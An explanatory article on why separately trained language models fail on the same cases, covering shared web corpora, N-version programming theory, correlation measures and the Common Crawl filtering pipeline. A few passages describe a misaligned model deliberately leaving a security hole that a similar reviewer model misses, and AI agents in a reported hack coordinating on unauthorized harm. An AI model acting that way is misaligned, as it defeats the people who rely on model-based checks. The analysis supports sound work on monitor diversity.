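# Shared training data and standard architectures among separately trained language models

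## What "trained from scratch" does and does not make independent

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Many companies, universities and nonprofits build such models, and a good number train them from scratch, starting with random numbers rather than another developer's finished model. Two models trained this way do not descend from a common model, but their developers tend to draw on the same public archive of web pages, filter it in similar ways, split the text with similar tools and use networks of nearly the same design.

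Independence between models matters when, for example, a company has one model write code and another check it. If both have the same blind spots, the checker will miss more mistakes than the company might expect. Training the models separately may or may not prevent this.

### From raw text to a finished model

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so outsiders can follow every step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents models of two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, the adjustable numbers in the network that store what the model learns.

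The work starts with the pretraining corpus, the text a model first learns from. Olmo 3's contains about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other material, selected from 9 trillion cleaned tokens. Raw web pages make poor training material, so developers filter out junk, remove duplicates and decide how much of each source to include. The corpus and these choices together make up the data recipe. The Olmo team says its sources are largely of the same types as those in other open recipes. The new elements were a large collection of scientific PDFs, faster tools for finding duplicates and new methods for setting the proportions.

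A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the common method, byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of symbols in a sample of text and merges it into one symbol. Words that are frequent in that sample end up whole, and rare ones end up in pieces. Meta, Google and DeepSeek each trained a tokenizer on their own pretraining data, but Olmo 3's derives from cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer. So even before training begins, a from-scratch model can contain a component from another laboratory.

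The architecture is the layout of the calculations that turn a string of tokens into a prediction. Olmo 3 is a decoder-only transformer, which means each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The architecture determines how many weights there are and how they connect, but not their starting values, which a program sets to random numbers. A seed, the number given to the random number generator, determines those starting values and usually the order of the training text.

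During pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. This continues for trillions of tokens. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024. Many developers now add a shorter phase, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) calls midtraining, on more specialised text such as code, mathematics and worked instructions. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, and a further phase used 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the size of the model, from a mix rich in long documents. The result is the base model, which can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant.

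Post-training makes the base model usable. The Olmo team trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, such as a mathematical answer that a program can confirm is correct. The team used the same base model to make Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning at length, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

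These two siblings share nearly all of their training text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the Olmo 3 family's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the total, compared with roughly 6.1 trillion for all earlier training. SmolLM3, another open model, had 37.5 billion unique tokens of post-training after 8 trillion of pretraining. Token counts probably understate the effect of post-training, though. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that the Olmo team spent on its 32-billion-weight Think model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent capability improvements to techniques that developers apply after initial training. Siblings can behave quite differently despite being trained on almost the same text.

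### Degrees of kinship

"Independent" has a narrow technical meaning in some of this literature. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call two models independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if both models learned from identical data or one learned from the other's outputs. This definition suits their purpose of finding out whether someone has built on another developer's model without saying so. Their tests compare weights, and they identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B.

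They also trained two models with the 7-billion-weight OLMo design on the same corpus, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The tests treated these two as unrelated, which is correct under the definition. But for someone who hopes that one model will catch the other's mistakes, they are about as closely related as separately trained models can be.

Most separately trained pairs are less closely related than that. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a typical small case, pretrained two models of 3 billion and 400 million weights from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of web pages selected for educational value. The team trained its own tokenizer but used a heavily modified version of Nanochat, a public codebase by Andrej Karpathy. According to the paper, many of the basic choices, including dataset, architecture and training settings, came from Nanochat.

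FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages, and so do the web pages in Olmo 3's corpus. That gives four degrees of kinship, from closest to most distant:

| Pair of models | What they share | What is separate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two post-trained copies of one base model | Everything up to the base model | Post-training | Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct |
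| Two runs on one data recipe with different seeds | Corpus, tokenizer, architecture | Starting weights, usually data order | The two OLMo runs of Zhu and colleagues |
| Two runs on different recipes made from the same crawl | The underlying web pages, often much of the architecture | Filtering, mixing, seed, sometimes the tokenizer | Olmo 3 and the FineWeb-Edu models |
| Two runs on data with little in common | Perhaps the architecture | Nearly all of the text, and the seed | Hypothetical: one model trained on English web pages, one on Chinese court archives |

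Some developers pretrain by distillation, which does not fit the table. In distillation, a new model learns to reproduce the scores that an existing model gives to each possible next token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model for use on people's own devices, whose base model was trained this way from a model called Muse Spark. A model trained by distillation could start from random weights, and so count as independent by the narrow definition, but still take on the existing model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

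The table also ranks pairs of models by what went into them, and pairs that share more do not always produce more similar outputs. Zhu and colleagues measured how far models differ in their next-token predictions. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further, differed more from Llama 2 than did the original LLaMA, which Meta had trained separately but in a similar way.

Buyers often can't see how a model was built and have only the vendor's name to judge by. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public corpora, sometimes build on common base models, and test against the same benchmarks.

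*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by the randomness of a particular training run, which retraining with a new seed may fix, from errors caused by the data. If a rare group of people is missing from the shared data, every model can fail on them however many times the developer reruns the training.

### Why independence is worth having

Suppose three models review the same work and each misses 10% of the faults. If their failures are independent, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 10 faults out of 10,000. If they fail on exactly the same cases, all three miss 1,000 out of 10,000. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so measuring it separately for each model would not distinguish them.

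The gap between independent and correlated failure widens quickly as the group grows. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, run the same calculation for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They consider techniques for making a single AI system safe, but the same arithmetic applies to a group of models. Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes, and there is evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than their error rates alone would predict.

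Using diverse models is meant to guard against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model might deliberately leave a security hole in some code. A second copy of that model would be a poor reviewer because it has the same flaw from training. A model from a separate training run might not have that flaw, and would then have no reason to let the hole pass. The safeguard fails if both models have the same misalignment, for example because they picked it up from the same text.

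Tieman and Markou (2026) give a recent example of many agents going wrong together in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. In the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had authorized, and few of those involved refused. Counting agents, or even providers, gives little idea of whether a group will fail together in this way. Tieman and Markou focus instead on whether the models differ in ways relevant to the failure.

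### The component-sharing hypothesis

Concern about shared ingredients predates the current models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of models that developers adapt to many tasks, called for research into whether training on similar data might cause uniform failures. It also stated that "Homogenization is not inevitable."

A year later Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned the worry into something testable. Their motivating case was hiring. If all employers screen applications with similar software, the same unlucky applicant may get rejected everywhere. Their component-sharing hypothesis reads: "If deployed algorithmic systems share components, outcome homogenization will increase". Outcome homogenization means that the same people get the bad outcome from every system, and the measure is a ratio:

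homogenization = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' individual failure rates)

The ratio is 1 if failures are independent, and higher if the same people experience multiple failures more often than independence would predict. For the three reviewers above, it is 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 100 if they fail on identical cases. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) demonstrates that verdicts about whether models are too alike change with the baseline, and with the models and questions compared.

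Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared data by training small classifiers, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on three sets of records: US census responses, German credit contracts and law students. The classifiers predicted different things about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. In the "fixed" setting, all the classifiers learned from the same sample of people. In the "disjoint" setting, each learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same pool.

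The fixed setting was usually more homogeneous than the disjoint one, at nearly identical error rates. In some cases the two were equally homogeneous, or the disjoint setting was more so. The researchers attributed this partly to the sensitivity of the results, which depend on the cases that every classifier gets wrong.

The disjoint setting resembles two corpora built from different documents in the same crawl. On the census data, the advantage of separate samples was clearest when the samples were small. On the credit and law school data, some advantage remained even after error rates had levelled off. Language model corpora run to trillions of tokens, so if the census pattern carries over, training on different documents from the same web may not make models much more independent. Whether it carries over is very uncertain, because these classifiers were so simple.

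The test of shared foundation models gave the hypothesis weaker support. For language, the researchers adapted one model, RoBERTa, to four text classification tasks using three methods that leave different amounts of it unchanged. Freezing the whole model and training only a small classifier on top produced the most homogeneous outcomes, as the hypothesis predicts. But a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced about as much homogeneity as one that updated all of them, so the number of shared weights is probably the wrong measure.

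In the image experiments, the models trained from scratch had the most homogeneous failures, even though they didn't share a foundation model. The tasks were to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models were built on CLIP, a foundation model trained on a huge collection of images and captions. The from-scratch models had the same architecture but started from random weights and learned only from the celebrity photographs. Bommasani and colleagues conjecture that these models picked up the quirks of that one set of photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from doing the same.

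## Why separately built systems can fail on the same cases

Software engineers ran into this problem decades before large language models. In the 1970s they proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over.

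Multi-version programming assumes that separate teams make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read a set of radar points, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To be included, each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used different tests for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

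They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the published failure rates imply that this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

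Similar teaching at one university does not explain this, because the shared faults the researchers analysed all involved programs from both universities. One of these faults concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson blamed this on a poor grasp of geometry and not on the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

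About half of the faults involved two or more programs, possibly because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Testing may also catch one-off mistakes more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that remain would tend to be shared.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method objected anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Later experimenters found far fewer shared failures when programmers had better training and a stable specification.

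### Why independent work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why shared failures should be expected even if the teams never communicate. They considered all the programs that a population of programmers might write from one specification, and defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that fail on input x. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input.

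Now draw two programs at random and give both the same input x. The draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over all the inputs the system will meet:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so (E[θ])² would be the joint failure rate if programs failed independently. The variance of θ is the amount by which the actual joint failure rate exceeds this. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that comes up is equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs drawn this way will on average fail together more often than if their failures were independent, however strictly the teams are kept apart.

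Suppose that 90% of items have θ = 0.02 and the other 10% have θ = 0.5. Then:

- The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068.
- Independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.068² ≈ 0.0046.
- The true joint failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025, over five times higher.

When one system is used to check another, the checker fails on about 37% of the items the first system gets wrong (0.025 ÷ 0.068), even though it fails on only 6.8% of items overall. This is because most of the first system's failures are on the hard items, which are also hard for the checker.

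The result describes averages over many possible draws, so two particular programs may still fail on completely different inputs. A low failure rate does not make failures independent, because independence depends on how evenly the failures are spread across inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a single version fails twice in 10,000 uses on average. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. When some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions.

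Adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable. If θ, the proportion of versions that fail on a given input, is above 0.5, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on that input. In one illustration, the system is most reliable with seven versions and gets slightly worse as more are added.

### Drawing from two different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, for instance in different programming languages or with different algorithms. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and one version comes from each:

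P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two will fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

To continue the example, let method B have the same mix of difficulties as method A: 10% of its items are hard (θ = 0.5) and the rest are easy (θ = 0.02). The average failure rate is 0.068 for both methods. The joint failure rate depends on how far the two sets of hard items overlap:

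| Share of A's hard items that are also hard for B | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.025 | 5.5 times as high |
| Half | 0.014 | 3 times as high |
| One tenth | 0.0046 | The same |
| None | 0.0023 | Half as high |

If the two sets of hard items were unrelated, chance would produce an overlap of one tenth. So even methods that share only half of their hard items are far from independent.

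### What counts as a new method for a language model

For language models, the method is everything the developer chooses before any randomness enters: the data recipe, tokenizer, architecture and training settings. θ(x) is the share of all possible training runs under that method that would produce a model that fails on item x. Training with a new seed produces another model from the same method, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies. On average, two such models fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent.

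A new corpus or architecture reduces shared failures only if it changes which items are hard. Two corpora can contain different documents but both have almost nothing about some obscure subject, so questions about it will be hard for models trained on either corpus. An ambiguous question may be hard for every model, whatever its training.

The models in use fit this description only loosely. Developers choose which run to release, and they often adjust a model after seeing its test results. Estimating θ directly would also take many full training runs, which is too expensive for large models. Researchers can instead vary one ingredient at a time in small models, or compare finished models and measure how much their failures overlap.

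### Three ways to measure shared failure

Such comparisons start from a failure matrix, a term used in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023). The matrix has a row for each item and a column for each model, with a 1 where the model failed and a 0 where it succeeded.

**Error agreement** is the share of items on which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the items that both get wrong. Calculating it requires knowing which wrong answer each model gave. On a question with four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones will agree a third of the time, so that is the natural baseline. On open-ended questions, chance agreement is usually close to zero. Error agreement measures how often the models' wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong.

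**Pairwise error correlation (ρ)** is the ordinary correlation between two columns of the failure matrix. If the models fail at rates p₁ and p₂ and fail together at rate p₁₂, then:

ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Independent failures give ρ = 0, and identical failures give ρ = 1. In the first worked example above, ρ is about 0.33. The measure is awkward for models with very different failure rates. If one model fails on 1% of items and another on 30%, ρ can't exceed about 0.15, even if the better model fails only on items that the worse one also fails.

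**The all-wrong rate (β)** is the share of items that every model in a group gets wrong. A system that selects among the models' answers, whether by a vote or by sending each question to the most suitable model, can't have an accuracy above 1 − β, because on those items there is no right answer to select (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*).

It is tempting to estimate β from ρ, since pairs are easier to study than large groups. With two models this works, because ρ and the two failure rates determine how often both fail. With three it doesn't. Suppose three models answer 100 questions, and compare two ways their failures could fall:

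| Which models fail | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 0 |
| Only 1 and 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Only 1 and 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Only 2 and 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Only 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Only 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Only 3 | 10 | 0 |
| None | 60 | 70 |

In both scenarios, each model fails on 20 questions and each pair fails together on 10, so ρ is (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 = 0.375 for every pair. But β is 10% in scenario A and zero in scenario B.

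Turning A into B takes 10 questions from the top row, adds 10 to each row where exactly two models fail, takes 10 from each row where one fails, and adds 10 to the bottom row. Each model loses 20 failures and gains 20, and each pair loses 10 joint failures and gains 10, so ρ does not change. Smaller swaps produce every value of β between those of A and B. Chen states the result for any group of three or more models and notes that the underlying mathematics is a classical fact about probability distributions.

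Even with a low β, some ways of combining the models are unsafe. A majority is wrong on 10 questions in scenario A and 30 in scenario B, so a simple vote does worse in B if the two failing models give the same wrong answer. Only a system that can identify which model to trust would benefit from B's lower β.

The gap between ρ and β matters more in large groups. Chen considers a simple case in which all models fail together on a fraction π of items and fail independently on the rest. As the group grows, β falls towards π but never below it. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the items on which all models fail together have θ = 1, so drawing more models will never produce one that gets them right.

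None of the three measures explains why models fail together. Toups and colleagues compare the rate of joint failures with the rate expected if the systems failed independently. They don't adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another. For example, they easily labelled a sample of facial expressions that three commercial systems had all misread. The cause hardly matters to someone relying on a group of models, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether shared training data is responsible. If a question's answer key is wrong, even unrelated models will be marked wrong together when they answer correctly.

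### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and in the summer of 2026 three groups of researchers returned to the old question of whether separately written versions fail on the same cases.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification. It used 23 models in five coding tools, each writing in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

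That ratio of 3.7 probably understates how alike the faulty programs were, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for roughly three quarters of the expected figure. In 158 pairs, the programs came from different coding tools and both failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common fault was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle will contain them if they form an obtuse triangle. Shared training text could have taught the models this shortcut, and Ron and colleagues list shared corpora among the possible confounders. But human programmers also made shared mistakes in this specification's geometry, so the fault may have arisen because this part of the task is hard.

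Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Much of this reduction came from outvoting the one very bad program, which alone contributed 218 of the 387. Voting could not remove the common fault when two members of a group had it, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered many more tasks: 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They asked how much of the improvement that independence would allow a majority vote actually delivers. For groups of three programs, the answer was:

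| How the group was formed | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 |
| All in the same programming language | 0.37 |
| In at least two programming languages | 0.44 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 |

This is roughly what the theory predicts. Repeated attempts by one model use the same method, so they share its hard cases. Switching models changes the method somewhat, while rewording the prompt barely changes it. For all twelve models, adding other models' attempts helped more than adding further attempts by the same model. Even so, the most reliable pair of models (0.97) did not beat its stronger member alone (0.98).

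The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. So a failure matrix can make programs look more diverse than they are.

The study's independence baseline treats all tests of the same broad type as equally hard, so some of the measured correlation comes from differences in difficulty between tests. The study also left out the largest frontier models, and among the models it tested, the stronger ones had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones.

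Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, found some cases of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had described. For three small programming tasks, they paired programs written by 14 language models with old programs that people had submitted to an online judge. A pair counted as failing only if both programs failed.

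One comparison, on a task called 3n+1, used pairs of programs that individually failed once in 10,000 tests on average. If their failures were independent, a pair would be 10,000 times as reliable as a single program. Pairs of human-written programs were about 168 times as reliable, pairs of model-written programs about 3,300 times, and mixed pairs about 6,300 times. In some other selections of programs for this task, mixed pairs were more reliable than they would be if their failures were independent. Human programs and commercial models' programs tended to fail on different inputs. On each of 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs. The models had learned from human-written code, but their programs did not share all of its weaknesses.

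The most extreme ratios are unreliable. To reach such low failure rates, the researchers discarded the worst programs until the average was low enough, and a single kind of fault can dominate the programs that remain. Results also varied by task. On the Factovisors task, where single programs failed at a rate of one in 100,000, mixed pairs were only about 400 times as reliable as single programs. They would have been 100,000 times as reliable if the programs had failed independently. On a third task, a high proportion of the model-written programs failed on nearly every input, perhaps only because they did not print their answers in exactly the required format.

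## How one web crawl becomes many training corpora

Most open corpora start from one archive, Common Crawl. The source of the text partly determines how much a new corpus can change which items are hard for a model.

### The archive and what gets into it

Common Crawl is an American nonprofit with about 18 staff. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 to give web-scale data to researchers who couldn't run their own crawler, and his family's foundation is still the main funder. According to Common Crawl, its archive now exceeds 10 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and anyone can download it for free.

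Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month. The August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new, and the crawler had visited the other two thirds before. So a developer who combines several years of crawls will have many copies of the same pages.

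The crawler, CCBot, can visit only a small part of the web. To decide where to go, Common Crawl ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a site by following links:

H(x) = sum of 1 ÷ d(y, x) over all other sites y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from site y to site x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. In a mailing-list exchange, Hugo and Nagel's *Mixture of questions* (2023), Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl explained that a domain's rank determines how many of its pages the crawler samples. Another thread, *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, adds that the selection program skips addresses with low scores and caps the number from any one domain. The resulting crawl is a sample, and Common Crawl's *Frequently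 Asked Questions* confirms that the crawler doesn't generally capture whole websites.

Every corpus made from the archive inherits these choices. A specialist manual on a site that hardly anyone links to will probably be missing from all of these corpora, however carefully each developer filters.

The archive also lacks pages that require a login, which excludes a lot of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. Site owners can keep CCBot away with robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. Common Crawl cites a 2025 conference paper in which leaving out sites that block crawlers this way barely affected a model's general knowledge, so their absence may matter less than expected.

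In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl's archive held millions of paywalled news articles, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Common Crawl called several of the article's claims false and misleading. PPC Land also reported that when a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl drops the pages from later crawls and hides them in its search tools, but does not edit files it has already published. Old crawls therefore still contain pages that newer ones leave out.

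### One page on its way into a corpus

Suppose a plumber writes a 600-word blog post in English about bleeding a radiator. The page also contains a menu, a cookie notice and readers' comments.

The first step is to extract the text from each web page. Common Crawl supplies both the raw pages and a smaller plain-text version (about 6 tebibytes compressed in August 2026, against 85 for the raw pages). The plain-text version, which Google used for C4, an influential corpus from 2019, keeps menus and cookie notices along with the main text. Many later developers started from the raw pages instead and used tools such as Trafilatura, Resiliparse or jusText, which are designed to extract the main text. The tools differ in what they treat as main text, so the comments on a page may be included in only some of the resulting corpora.

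Next, a small program estimates the probability that a page is in English. C4 accepts a page only if that probability is at least 99%. FineWeb, a corpus that Hugging Face released in 2024, requires only 65%. A post full of part numbers could fail C4's test but pass FineWeb's.

Then come rules simple enough to run on billions of pages. Raffel and colleagues (2020), who built C4 to train Google's T5 model, used these among others:

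- Keep a line only if it has at least five words and ends in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark.
- Delete a page with fewer than three sentences.
- Delete a page that contains any word on a public list of obscene words.
- Delete a page that contains a curly bracket, because those usually come from computer code.
- Delete a page that contains "lorem ipsum", the dummy text of unfinished websites.

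The first rule removes the plumber's menu and the list of tools because their lines don't end in full stops. One stray curly bracket would delete the whole post.

Another popular set of rules comes from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. At least 80% of the words must contain a letter. At most 90% of the lines may begin with a bullet point, and at most 30% may end in an ellipsis. The page must contain at least two of eight common English words, such as "the", "of" and "with". This last rule removes lists of search keywords that look like English but contain no sentences.

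Developers reuse these rules because they are public and take little compute to run, but they don't always use all of them. Hugging Face's researchers tested C4's rules separately and found that the final punctuation rule improved benchmark scores most. It also deleted about 30% of the text, so they left it out of FineWeb.

Corpora filtered by the same rules can have the same gaps. Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that the word list used to filter C4 disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. Any other corpus filtered with that list is likely to have the same gap, even if it comes from different months of the crawl.

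Many recent recipes then score each remaining page with a small model called a quality classifier. Filtering by score can remove far more text than the rules do.

### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Other websites may have copied the radiator post and changed a few words. A search for identical pages would miss these copies. Comparing every pair among two billion pages would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ comparisons, so most developers use a shortcut called MinHash.

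It starts by cutting each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity s of documents A and B is the number of different runs that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either:

s = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

A 600-word post has 596 runs if none repeats. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them and lowers s only to about 0.98. Changing ten widely spaced words alters 50, which leaves 546 shared runs out of 646 and lowers s to about 0.85.

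A hash function then turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. For each document, the program keeps only the smallest number. Each run in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents' smallest numbers match only if the run with the smallest number overall occurs in both, so they match with probability s. Repeating this with 128 hash functions reduces each document to 128 numbers, and the share that match between two documents estimates s.

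Comparing these lists for every pair would still be too slow, so the program divides each list into, for example, 8 bands of 16 numbers. It treats two documents as near-duplicates if they agree on all 16 numbers in at least one band. Documents that agree on a band end up in the same group when the program sorts by that band, so it never needs to compare the rest. A particular band matches with probability s¹⁶, and all eight fail to match with probability (1 − s¹⁶)⁸. This gives:

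P(match) = 1 − (1 − s¹⁶)⁸

The number and size of the bands make a large difference:

| Setting | s = 0.7 | s = 0.85 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bands of 16 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 14 bands of 8 (FineWeb) | 0.56 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 450 bands of 20 (RefinedWeb) | 0.30 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Deduplication with 8 bands of 16 hash functions misses a copy of the radiator post with ten changed words slightly more than half the time. FineWeb's setting catches nearly all such copies, but it also matches more than half of the pairs whose similarity is only 0.7. The setting for RefinedWeb, a 2023 corpus from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is better at separating near-copies from these less similar pairs, but it needs 9,000 hash functions.

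Developers must also decide whether to look for duplicates within each crawl or across all of them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in the paper on its first large language model (2024) that removing duplicates within a single crawl eliminated 22% of documents, while removing them across 91 crawls eliminated 90%. Hugging Face tried removing duplicates across all crawls for FineWeb, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. In one old crawl, the text that deduplication kept was worse training material than the text it removed. The team then chose to deduplicate each crawl separately. If the radiator post stayed online for years, it might appear once in DeepSeek's corpus and dozens of times in FineWeb.

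### Mixing in other sources

Web pages rarely make up the whole corpus. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that developers add sources that the crawl covers badly or that they consider especially good, such as computer code and books. The text for Meta's first LLaMA model (2023) was 82% Common Crawl data, with 67% taken from the crawl's pages and 15% from C4, a dataset drawn from the same archive. Code, Wikipedia and books contributed 4.5% each, scientific papers from arXiv 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%.

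The Olmo 3 mix from 2025 is about 76% web pages, 14% academic and other PDFs, and 7% code. Most of the rest is web pages about mathematics and papers from arXiv. Developers can choose different proportions, but the sources they add to the web crawl don't add much variety between corpora, because developers who include Wikipedia or arXiv are drawing on the same collection of text.

### Corpora made from other corpora

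Developers of open corpora usually copy earlier rules and tools, and sometimes include an entire earlier corpus. CCNet, a widely copied tool that Meta released in 2019, sorts Common Crawl pages by language, removes repeated paragraphs and scores pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia.

| Corpus | What it reused | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (Google, 2019) | A public list of obscene words | T5; part of LLaMA's data |
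| The Pile (EleutherAI, 2020) | Existing collections of books, emails and subtitles | GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia |
| RefinedWeb (Technology Innovation Institute, 2023) | Gopher's rules, CCNet's language identification | Falcon |
| RedPajama (Together, 2023) | LLaMA's recipe, CCNet and C4 itself | RedPajama-INCITE, OpenLLaMA |
| Dolma (Allen Institute for AI, 2023) | CCNet, rules from C4 and Gopher, and C4 itself | The first OLMo models |
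| FineWeb (Hugging Face, 2024) | Much of RefinedWeb's pipeline, Gopher's rules and most of C4's | SmolLM3, through FineWeb-Edu |
| DCLM-Baseline (a consortium of universities and companies, 2024) | RefinedWeb's rules | DCLM-7B, OLMo 2; part of SmolLM3's data |
| Nemotron-CC (Nvidia, 2024) | DCLM's quality classifier, FineWeb-Edu's way of grading pages | Nemotron-H |
| FineWeb-2 (Hugging Face, 2024) | FineWeb's pipeline, adapted to more than 1,000 languages | Apertus |
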